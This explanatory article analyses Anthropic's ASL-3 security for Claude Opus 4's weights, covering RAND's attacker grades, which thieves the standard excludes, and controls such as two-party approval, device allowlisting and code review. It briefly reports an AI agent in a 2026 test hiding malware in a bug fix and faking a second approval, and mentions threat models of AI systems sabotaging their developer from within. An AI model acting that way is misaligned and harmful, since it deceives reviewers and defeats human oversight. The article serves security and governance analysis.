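# How Anthropic protected the model weights of Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard

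## Why stolen model weights matter and how attackers are graded

Claude Opus 4 is a large language model that the American AI company Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. It was the first model Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which has two sets of safeguards. The deployment safeguards limit what users can get the model to do, and the security safeguards are meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights.

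Model weights are the numbers an AI model uses in the calculations that turn input text into output text. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model gives useful answers. The finished weights contain what the model has learned, and they are stored as computer files that are expensive to produce but easy to copy. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, studied the theft of weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research behind the model.

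### What a thief gets

Ordinary users of Claude have no access to the weights. They send text to a server, which runs the model and sends text back, so Anthropic can intervene at several points. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), separate language models called classifiers screen Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only on biological weapons. Slower monitoring programs check the traffic afterwards. If someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around the safeguards, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers against it within days or weeks.

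Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring are separate from the weights, so a thief who loads a copy of the weights onto other computers can run the model without them. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, similarly noted that people can run models with openly published weights on their own or rented computers, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse.

Claude's training to refuse dangerous requests is one safeguard that stays with stolen weights, because it changes the weights themselves. But it offers little protection against someone who has the weights, because further training (fine-tuning) can probably undo it. Anthropic acknowledged this in its policy, writing that a model might be unable to pass the company's misuse tests at all once its weights were public.

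A stolen copy also lets the thief use the model for as long as they need. Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that an AI model would help a weapons-maker mostly through repeated exchanges over a long project, and much less by supplying single facts. A user on Anthropic's servers has to get past the classifiers throughout such a project, whereas someone with a stolen copy can keep asking until the work is done, and Anthropic cannot recall the files. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked permanently, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

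The thief needs two other things, and RAND did not think either would be much of an obstacle. The first is computing power. In early 2024, RAND estimated that running a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or under $7 per million words. RAND writes this as about two thirds of a cent "per word", but it must mean per thousand words. The estimate covers only running costs. The thief must also own or rent machines big enough for a model whose weights may fill terabytes, so an amateur would probably find running the model harder than the price per token suggests.

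The second requirement is the architecture. RAND considered it harder to keep secret than the weights. Many more employees need to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and someone who already has the weights may be able to infer it from their structure.

Model weights are easier to guard than training methods because the files are large and most people who work with a model can use an interface that never gives them the full files. Weights are also the asset a thief can use soonest. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on the theft of research ideas, says that stolen weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. However, a good training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while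 the weights provide only one model.

### The safety levels in May 2025

Anthropic used its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to decide how heavily to guard a model. It first published the policy in September 2023 and had reached version 2.2 by May 2025. In the RSP, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk at an acceptable level. It named dangerous capabilities in advance as thresholds and tested new models against them. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) had a deployment standard and a security standard. A model had to move up a level if it crossed a threshold, or if Anthropic could not yet show that it was far enough below one. Anthropic had released every Claude model before Opus 4 under ASL-2.

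Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not concluded that the model could give such help, and it kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model could not.

ASL-2 and ASL-3 assume different attackers. In its announcement, Anthropic described ASL-2 security as a defence against opportunistic attempts to steal the weights, by people who try many targets and take whatever is poorly secured. ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, and Anthropic described these attackers as sophisticated groups outside government. The standard lists which groups are in scope and which are not (state programmes that specifically target Anthropic,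 for example, are excluded), but it doesn't quantify "highly protected" or "most". Outsiders therefore need an independent measure of attackers to judge how much protection the standard requires.

### RAND's grades of attacker and defence

AI companies were publishing policies that linked a model's dangers to the attackers it should be protected from. A year earlier, RAND had observed that these policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. Its 2024 study offered a common vocabulary.

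Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and another four had experience at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. In the acknowledgments, RAND lists Jason Clinton of Anthropic among the experts who contributed ideas and thanks Holden Karnofsky, who later defended Anthropic's policy, for help with editing, review and strategic thinking. A study like this needs people who know how AI companies store weights, but it also means that at least one Anthropic employee had some influence on the standard outsiders later used to judge the company. RAND stressed that not every expert agreed with every conclusion.

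From the interviews and the literature the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. They admitted a method to the list if they found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The vectors fall into nine categories:

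- running unauthorised code
- abusing existing credentials, such as stolen passwords
- breaking the access control system itself
- going around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten and less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, including imitation of a model through its answers
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access, up to an armed break-in or even a military takeover
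- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates

In most cases, RAND warned, weakness against a single vector is enough to compromise an organisation.

RAND then sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. The grade titles are only illustrative. The size of operation in the second column defines each grade and marks its rough upper limit.

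| Grade and title | Size of operation | Examples RAND gave | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000, no prior access | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own attack tools, no prior access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
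| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major existing infrastructure; or an insider with fewer means but significant access | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most such standard operations |
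| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, state access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

Each grade includes the capacities of the grades below it, and RAND described the boundaries as points on a continuum. OC3 is unusual because it groups a lone employee with a grudge with a ten-person criminal team. They have little in common except that, in RAND's judgement, a robust defence against either costs about the same. The required measures only partly overlap, so a company could defend well against the criminals and badly against the employee, and a single OC3 label would not show the difference. This matters for Anthropic's standard, which covers some insiders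 but not others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the grades unchanged in 2026.

### How RAND scored attacks

RAND scored the feasibility of each attack vector for each grade of attacker from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. These chances are for a single operation against an average technology company with only the basic protections of SL1. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further steps. The score also accounts for whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk.

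Three rows give the flavour:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting an individual zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker uses it. RAND's experts thought a strong criminal group had a 60 to 80 per cent chance of finding and using one. Candidate placement means getting an agent hired, and the experts thought almost no one except states could do it.

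Across the whole table, 10 of the 38 vectors score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. If Anthropic's ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards correspond to OC2 and OC3, which is only a loose match given the exclusions in ASL-3, the move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 nearly doubled the number of methods that a defender has to take seriously.

The scores are expert judgements and are less precise than they look as percentages. Experts gave estimates, commented on RAND's provisional figures, and then debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND called the result a conceptual "center of mass" because some answers were ranges or remarks that could not be averaged. The experts came much closer to agreement on OC1 to OC3 than on the two state grades. RAND also explained the numbers inconsistently. The notes to the table refer to an arbitrary attacker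 within the grade, while the accompanying guide refers to the attacker in that grade who is best at the method in question. Those could be very different attackers in OC3, which includes both gangs and employees.

The scores also don't measure the odds that somebody will steal Anthropic's weights. Anthropic's defences are well above SL1, which should lower each attempt's chance of success, but a valuable target attracts many attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If a method works 30 per cent of the time, a score of 2, five independent tries have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND thought its assessments might well be too low, since most state operations stay hidden for years and many never become public.

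RAND placed each protective measure in the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the type of attack it guards against. Precautions against planted job candidates therefore begin at SL4. The researchers then revised the lists with their experts, partly to add overlapping measures in case one fails.

Each RAND security level has a definition and a benchmark. The definition names the attackers a system can likely thwart, which for SL3 are OC3 attackers. The benchmark is RAND's estimate of the minimum measures needed to meet that definition, and it includes all the measures from the levels below. RAND said that the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could keep out most criminal groups without every SL3 measure, or adopt them all and still lose its weights through a configuration mistake. RAND also left it to others to decide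 which level a particular model needs, since that depends on how much harm a thief could do with it.

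## Which attackers the ASL-3 standard was meant to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. Its ASL-3 Security Standard names the groups that Anthropic had to keep away from the weights. Seven are in scope:

- hacktivists, who break into computer systems for a political cause
- criminal hacker groups
- organised cybercrime groups
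- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- internal employees
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

The standard leaves out state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new attack chains or by compromising an insider. It also leaves out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attack chains from zero-days. An attack chain is the series of steps from a first foothold, such as an employee's infected laptop, to the stolen files. Tools that look for familiar patterns may miss a new chain.

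A footnote limits "internal employees" to basic insiders, who neither have nor can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic made that change in May 2025, but the rest of the scope is older. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an unofficial copy in a public collection of AI policy documents, lists the same groups in the policy's October 2024 text. Anthropic had therefore separated criminals from states in the standard's scope seven months before it released Opus 4.

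The standard's scope is unclear for some state attacks. Anthropic described the state programmes in scope as untargeted and as not using new attack chains, but an attack can meet one condition without the other. For example, an intelligence agency could research Anthropic's staff carefully and then send them ordinary phishing emails, which would be a targeted attack that uses no new attack chain. The standard probably doesn't cover this, because Anthropic gave new attack chains only as an example of how a state might target the company. But the wording of the in-scope list suggests that it does.

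### The shorter list in the May 2025 report

Anthropic's report on Opus 4's protections restated the scope more briefly and kept most of the in-scope groups the same. Anthropic changed "internal employees" to "basic insiders", consistent with the RSP's footnote, and changed the untargeted state programmes to "undifferentiated attacks" by state-sponsored groups.

The exclusions changed more. The RSP excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, whereas the report excludes "nation-state attackers" without qualification. Read literally, this exclusion contradicts the report's inclusion of undifferentiated state attacks. The report also replaces the ten or so non-state groups with "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors". An APT is a skilled attacker who gets into a network and stays there, often for years. Security companies use the term for dozens of groups, most of them linked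 to states, so this exclusion could cover considerably more than ten groups.

Other summaries understate the exclusions. In the RSP's executive summary, for example, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against "non-state attackers", with no exception for the ten best-resourced groups. Where these accounts differ, the full standard should take precedence, since the report presents its list as a summary of the RSP and reprints the standard in an appendix. But a reader of only the report's main text would think Anthropic had excluded more attackers than it had.

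### Why Anthropic stopped at non-state attackers

Anthropic gave its reason in a single clause: further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded groups' ability to do harm. The rest of the argument has to come from other parts of the policy. In its best form it goes like this:

1. The weapons threshold behind Opus 4's ASL-3 release, which Anthropic calls CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), concerns help to amateurs. The danger is that many more people could then cause mass casualties, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.
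2. A state weapons programme already employs specialists. Help that turns a science graduate into a competent weapons-maker gives such a programme little.
3. A model that did help states would have to reach a higher threshold, CBRN-4. Anthropic tests for this before it releases a model under ASL-3.
4. If the model falls well short of CBRN-4, a state that steals it is about as dangerous as before, while a terrorist group that steals it may be much more dangerous.
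5. Defending against states costs far more than defending against criminals and terrorists, so Anthropic should size its security to the thieves who would gain something.

The CBRN-4 threshold is well above CBRN-3. For CBRN-3, Anthropic considers people who have money and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. It compares what they could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. For CBRN-4, the model would have to raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

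This argument does not justify leaving states out permanently. Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections but expected to require them for any model that reached CBRN-4. RAND (2024) judged that SL4, the level meant to stop standard state operations, requires companies to give up much more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do, and that no company could yet achieve SL5.

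Anthropic's second consideration is probably the best part of its case. Its CBRN-3 threat models involve large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works reliably, than from theft. A would-be terrorist could copy a jailbreak from a web forum without having to break into a data centre. Spending heavily to keep out foreign intelligence services would have left that easier route open.

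Under a later version of the policy, Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

### Skilled hackers without weapons experts

Attackers skilled enough to be out of scope will often have weapons expertise already, as Anthropic assumes in its argument, but a skilled hacker may know little biology. Anthropic decides which attackers to exclude mainly by how they break in, while its justification for excluding them depends on what they could do with the model afterwards.

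The mismatch is clearest for the ten or so non-state groups. A rich criminal organisation might employ some of the world's best hackers but no biologists. It would then be an amateur at making weapons, which is the kind of user CBRN-3 describes. The same is true of some governments, since RAND placed many intelligence agencies in OC4 and presumably not all of their governments have bioweapons programmes.

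Anthropic could reply that a government has the money to hire a few microbiologists, which is easier than stealing a frontier model, so the model would give it little extra help in making a biological weapon. This argument is persuasive about states but less so about a criminal group, which would have to recruit scientists for an illegal weapon without anyone reporting it, and might well prefer to use a model.

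The CBRN-4 test may also understate what a state could do with a stolen model. Anthropic runs its dangerous-capability tests on models without their safety training, since a thief could remove it, and allows for improvements that a model's new owner might make. But it considers only "widely accessible" improvements, which it defined as techniques available to a moderately resourced group. This excludes anything that needs a lot of custom infrastructure or confidential information, and a state weapons programme may have both. It could train a stolen copy further on classified research and end up with a better weapons assistant than the one Anthropic tested.

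Under the policy, testers should allow for the resources of realistic attackers, and Anthropic leaves some margin in case someone steals a model in the months after testing and improves it. Anthropic acknowledges that these effects are very difficult to estimate. The countries with the best classified data also tend to have the best weapons scientists, who need the model least. It is uncertain how much the model would help a middling programme that has useful secrets but too few experts.

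Finally, "ability to do harm" in practice means ability to do harm with these weapons. Anthropic named sophisticated cyberattacks as another capability that might need stronger safeguards, but had not set a threshold for them. A state might benefit a good deal from using a stolen model for hacking, and a test for CBRN-4 would not detect that benefit.

### If the thief passes the weights on

Besides using the weights itself, a state could give a copy to an ally or to an armed group it sponsors, publish the files to embarrass an American company, or lose them to another thief. The last possibility has precedents. RAND listed several US intelligence agencies among organisations that had suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and it cited a 2017 press report that WikiLeaks claimed to have a trove of the CIA's hacking tools.

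In the days after Anthropic released Opus 4, critics objected that someone might steal the model without having any interest in weapons. A government might steal it because it writes good software, or because the country's AI companies would like to study it. The critics were mostly AI safety researchers, and they were arguing about the policy without having audited Anthropic's systems. If the model would not help a weapons programme, we still can't infer much about how likely such a theft is, or anything about who would have the copy five years later.

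Anthropic's list of attackers seems to allow for stolen weights spreading beyond the thief. It includes hacktivists and corporate spies, who have no obvious use for a biological weapon. One reason to include them is that a copy they stole might reach someone who does. Another is that defences good enough to stop a criminal gang would stop them anyway. If the risk of spread is a reason to keep the weights from a corporate spy, it is also a reason to keep them from a foreign intelligence service, even if the service itself would gain little.

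How much this matters depends on the odds, which Anthropic did not publish. Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a state steals the weights, and a 10 per cent chance that a copy in a state's hands gets loose:

30% × 10% = 3%

Now suppose ASL-3 holds the chance of theft by criminals to 4 per cent, and that half of all criminal thefts lead to a loose copy:

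4% × 50% = 2%

On these numbers, theft by states, which the standard does not cover, is more dangerous than theft by criminals, even though states keep the weights to themselves nine times out of ten. Better defences against criminals would further increase the states' share of the remaining risk.

Anthropic might say that 10 per cent is far too high. A state that stole a frontier model would have good reasons to keep it secret. Publishing the weights would expose the operation and give the state's rivals the same model, and a pathogen made by amateurs could kill the state's own citizens. If only a few hundred officials used the copy in secret, there also wouldn't be the large numbers of users in Anthropic's threat model. So states would probably rarely release the weights on purpose, but these reasons give less assurance against accidental release.

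The comparison with jailbreaks supports Anthropic's case less than it first appears to. A jailbreak may well be more likely than a theft, but Anthropic aims to counter a jailbreak within days or weeks and can do nothing about weights that are already public. Theft can therefore contribute more risk than jailbreaks even if it is rarer, because its effects can last for years.

A stolen copy of Opus 4 would add less risk once other developers had released equally capable models with weaker protections. The RSP has a similar provision. If another company passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the total risk. Until then, Anthropic's case for excluding state attackers is fairly strong if a state keeps the stolen weights to itself, but incomplete if the weights spread,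 because the RSP doesn't argue that they won't.

### The other trigger for ASL-3 security

A model can also require ASL-3 security because of its ability to do AI research. Anthropic calls this threshold AI R&D-4, defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 because of concerns about weapons rather than AI research ability, but the same standard applies at both the weapons and research thresholds and excludes the same attackers.

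An automated AI researcher is most useful to someone who can run a great many copies of it and then train new models on the results. A large state or a rival AI company can do that, but a terrorist cell cannot, and the state or company also has expertise that makes the stolen model more useful. The weapons argument therefore fails for automated AI research, because it relies on amateurs gaining the most from the model and states the least. The standard covers rival companies that resort to espionage (some rivals are also cloud firms that run Claude), but not states that target Anthropic.

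On the last page of the RSP, Anthropic wrote that the threat models relevant to the AI R&D-4 threshold "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and instead involve AI systems that sabotage the company from within. It therefore promised an affirmative case for any model at that threshold. This is a written argument that identifies the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them.

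If internal sabotage is the main danger, it matters much less which outsiders the security standard covers. But then it is hard to see why AI R&D-4 triggers the ASL-3 Security Standard but not the deployment standard. Anthropic must have thought that theft mattered to some extent, and it did not explain why theft by a criminal gang would matter more than theft by a government.

Anthropic's earlier position was stricter. In the October 2024 text that AGORA preserves, a single threshold covered both automating entry-level research and dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic warned that either could lead to rapid and unpredictable advances. It required at least ASL-3 security, but expected to need protection against state-level thieves, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration".

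In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, and only the upper one, AI R&D-5, kept the requirement for protection against states. That threshold is very high. Anthropic defined it in terms of effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It estimated that the effective compute behind the most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. AI R&D-5 requires two years of that growth in one:

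35 × 35 ≈ 1,000-fold in a year (1,225 before Anthropic's rounding)

A model could therefore do a junior researcher's job, and speed up its developer's work quite a lot, while Anthropic protected it only against non-state thieves. This part of the ASL-3 scope has the weakest published justification. Anthropic recorded the split in the changelog but didn't explain there why the lower threshold no longer required stronger protection. Its remark about sabotage came about six weeks later, as part of its explanation for excluding more insiders.

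### Where the scope fits RAND's grades

Anthropic listed RAND's study among the guidance it would follow where appropriate, but the RSP does not assign ASL-3 to a RAND level. Its wording for ASL-2, a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", is nearly RAND's definition of SL2. The table gives an approximate match for ASL-3.

| Attackers | In scope of ASL-3? | Nearest RAND grade | How well they match |
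|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists and criminal groups | Yes | OC1 to OC3, depending on skill | Well |
| Terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | Yes | OC3 | Well |
| Basic insiders | Yes | Below the OC3 insider, who has significant access | Partly |
| Insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights | No | OC3 | Badly |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | Mostly OC2 | Well, if one grades the operation |
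| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No | OC4 | Roughly |
| States that target Anthropic | No | Mostly OC4 and OC5 | Well for large operations, badly for small ones |

The match is cleanest for outside criminals. All the outside groups that RAND gave as examples of OC3 appear on Anthropic's list.

Including some state activity doesn't raise the standard to OC4, because RAND grades operations by the resources behind them, and even a powerful state can run an operation with few resources. A government that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies is acting much like a capable hacking group on a low-priority job, which RAND placed in OC2.

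Anthropic excludes groups that both have state-level resources and can build new attack chains from zero-days. A criminal gang that buys one zero-day and uses it in an otherwise familiar attack remains in scope. This agrees with RAND, which wrote that a defender at SL3 must assume attackers may have zero-days or other unexpected capabilities. The number of excluded groups may not stay at ten. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expected AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable.

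The ASL-3 standard differs most from RAND's SL3 in its treatment of insiders. RAND's OC3 category includes an employee with significant access to the company's systems, and RAND called reducing insider risk a key goal of SL3. Among insiders, ASL-3 covers only employees without access to the systems that process the weights. Meeting ASL-3 in full would therefore not show that Anthropic had met RAND's definition of SL3.

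A smaller gap concerns modest state operations. A government could assign a team within OC3's limits of ten people and $1 million to steal Claude's weights. RAND might rate the attack above OC3 if the team could draw on state resources such as legal cover, but would otherwise rate it OC3. Anthropic would exclude it from the standard's scope either way, because the team had specifically targeted the company.

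## Two-party approval, device controls and code review

Before choosing controls to protect Opus 4's weights, Anthropic listed six attack vectors. The first four are ways to get in: employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks, and cloud-hosted servers and services. The fifth is privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access gains more, and the sixth is exfiltration, in which they copy the weights out. Intruders usually need these last two steps however they get in, so controls on them protect against many different attacks.

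| Attack vector | What an attacker might do | Main published controls |
|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | Infect a laptop, phish a login, steal a phone | Lists of approved programs, monitoring software, hardware security keys |
| Supply chain | Tamper with a software library or a development tool | Scanning of outside code, signed changes, extra review, verified builds |
| Physical attack | Break into an office, plant a surveillance device, coerce an employee | Layered office security, guest management, secure destruction of storage media |
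| Cloud infrastructure | Attack a server that faces the internet, or find a badly configured one | Configuration standards, restricted storage locations, security review of infrastructure changes |
| Privilege escalation | Turn an ordinary account into one that can read the weights | Two-party control, minimal permissions, network segmentation |
| Exfiltration | Send the weights out over the network or through an outside service | Egress bandwidth control, network monitoring |

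Anthropic explicitly matched approved-program lists to employee devices, code review to the supply chain, and egress bandwidth control to exfiltration. The other matches between controls and vectors in the table are inferences from what each control does.

Anthropic counts coercion as a physical attack, but office security addresses it least well because it can't help an employee who is threatened at home. Two-party control probably offers the best protection, since the attacker would also have to threaten or deceive a second person.

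### How two-party control works

Anthropic's two-party approval goes back to its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, which compared the control to a vault that opens only when two people use two keys. The post recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and get it for a limited time. Anthropic said that major technology companies already worked this way and that even small AI labs could do the same. It wanted the rule to apply to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and was introducing it at the time.

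The policy history on a web page of Anthropic (2026) includes a more specific plan from October 2024. Employees would have to use a hardware device to request access to the weights, and would get only the smallest set of permissions the job required. By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the process, which has four steps:

1. An employee who needs access to the weights authenticates with a physical security key, a small device that proves the person's identity to the computer system.
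2. The employee gives a justification for the request.
3. A second person authorises it at the time of the request, so nobody can rely on an approval from last month.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

Automatic expiry matters because people rarely hand back access they no longer need. Without it, an engineer who needed the weights for one repair in March might still be able to read them in December, as might anyone who had taken over the engineer's account. Temporary access also makes monitoring easier, because security staff have fewer privileged accounts to watch and can treat any read of the weights without a matching request as suspicious.

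Anthropic did not publish how long access lasts, who may approve a request, or whether the approver sees what the employee does afterwards. These details affect how much protection the rule gives. For example, a thief has much less opportunity with an hour's access to one file than with a week's access to a whole storage system.

The two-party rule also can't cover everything that reads the weights. Anthropic described it as a requirement for employees, but the servers that run Claude for customers have to load the weights at all hours, so some automated accounts presumably need access that doesn't expire.

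Some employees may have kept standing access as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a hardening programme that the company began in April 2026, almost a year after it released Opus 4. The programme reduced the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems containing model weights or customer data. Some of those systems may have held only customer data, and an account on a system can't necessarily read every file there. But Anthropic had evidently not yet reached its 2023 goal that no person should have persistent access to critical systems.

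In 2023 Anthropic recommended two-party control partly as a defence against insiders. The ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights, so under the standard two-party control mainly defends against outsiders who take over an employee's account.

### Controls on employees' devices

Anthropic's October 2024 plan was to enforce binary allowlisting on every employee device, with a strict process for approving new software. Under binary allowlisting, a computer runs only the binaries (executable programs) on an approved list. Traditional antivirus software blocks programs that resemble known malware, so it may not recognise a brand-new piece of malware that an attacker tricks a researcher into opening. Allowlisting should still stop that malware because nobody has approved it.

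Anthropic combines allowlisting with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that monitors what programs do on a device, such as the files they open and the connections they make. EDR can catch an approved program that starts behaving strangely. Anthropic also buys hardware from vetted vendors, manages the configuration of employees' laptops, and monitors the devices' condition.

Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting and EDR together block "less sophisticated malware". This limited claim is justified, because both can be bypassed in well-known ways. A researcher's laptop has to run programming tools, and an allowlist that includes the Python interpreter may not check every Python script. An attacker can also exploit a flaw in an approved program, such as a web browser, and run malicious code inside it without starting a new program.

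RAND's experts rated strong criminal groups highly at finding and using zero-days, so some of the attackers in scope could probably compromise the laptop. Anthropic therefore needs its later controls to stop the criminals it promised to stop, as well as any states that might try.

### Code review and verified builds

Someone who can change Anthropic's software may not need permission to read the weights. A few extra lines in a program that loads the weights could send a copy elsewhere, and a change to the approval system could let a false request through. Anthropic therefore tightened the rules for code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, and each critical part of the code has a designated team responsible for it.

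Every commit (a recorded change to the code) must also carry a cryptographic signature. The author's computer produces the signature with a secret key, and others can check that it matches the author and the exact change. An attacker without the key can't pass off a change as a colleague's work or alter a signed change unnoticed. But a signature doesn't show that the code is harmless. An attacker who controls the author's laptop may be able to sign a malicious change with the author's key, so a reviewer still has to spot the problem.

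Anthropic uses Claude to help with some of this reviewing so that the extra checks don't slow engineers down too much. In May 2025, it used Claude for routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and for minor updates to changes that a reviewer had already approved. An attacker could exploit those minor updates by submitting a useful, harmless change, waiting for approval, and then adding malicious lines as a small correction.

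According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a Claude model checked proposed changes for common errors, obvious security flaws, and differences between what the author said a change did and what it actually did. The last check could catch a malicious change described as a "small correction", at least if the disguise was clumsy. People still reviewed code before it entered the shared codebases, including the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure. They reviewed only some research code, and Claude's checks applied mainly to infrastructure. Where appropriate, automated tests checked that a change had not broken a security rule, such as one that stops two machines from exchanging traffic.

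A two-person approval rule works only if two different people are involved. A test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 led to an attempt to get around such a rule. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, says that an AI agent with internet access tried to plant malware in an open-source project by hiding it in a legitimate bug fix and faking an approval from a second account it controlled. This would be much harder at Anthropic, where the second account would have to belong to an employee. Still, an attacker who took over two employees' accounts could satisfy the rule without deceiving a reviewer.

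Code review also can't catch tampering that happens after approval. Code usually passes through a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that turn it into a finished program. An attacker who controlled the pipeline could insert malware without changing the source code. Anthropic's pipeline follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for recording where a program came from and how it was built. Anthropic can check a program's signatures to confirm that it came from the expected code and build process.

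Verified builds protect against tampering, but they don't remove malicious code that is already in a component. If a volunteer who maintains a popular software library adds malware to it, Anthropic's pipeline could build that malware into a correctly signed program. Anthropic therefore also scans outside libraries and verifies software packages. Scanning works best for known problems.

### Barriers and decoys inside the network

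Network segmentation divides Anthropic's systems into areas with restricted connections between them. An intruder who takes over a machine for office software should not be able to connect directly to one that holds weights. They would have to find a permitted route and break through each boundary, which takes time and gives security staff more chances to notice. In its 2026 hardening programme, Anthropic also began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so a machine is no longer trusted just because it is inside the network.

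Anthropic also uses honeypots, which are decoy systems or files with no legitimate use, so anyone who opens one is probably an intruder or has made a mistake. The October 2024 plan included fake model weights. A thief searching for large, valuable files might well find these first, and the resulting alarm would be far more reliable than one triggered by an employee logging in at a strange hour. But an attacker who takes over an employee's account and follows that person's normal route to the real weights may never open a decoy or trigger its alarm.

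### A phished password

Some of the details below come from Anthropic's February 2026 report, so some of the controls may not have been in place when the company released Opus 4. To see how the controls work together, suppose an attacker sends a researcher a phishing link to a convincing copy of Anthropic's login page, and the researcher types in their password.

The password alone should be useless, because the researcher also needs a hardware key to log in. Many companies use six-digit codes for this second check, but a fake page can collect the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. A hardware key makes this attack harder because its response depends on the web address of the page requesting it, so a response meant for the fake address won't work on the real one.

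An attacker would also have to log in from a device that Anthropic manages. According to Anthropic, only explicitly approved devices can authenticate to systems containing model weights, so an attacker using their own computer would fail even with a valid password and key.

The attacker might instead try to steal a session token, a piece of data that a website gives a user's browser after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every click. Anyone who copies the token may be able to act as that user. To limit this, Anthropic requires privileged cloud accounts to authenticate again every hour, and its sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the token is valid.

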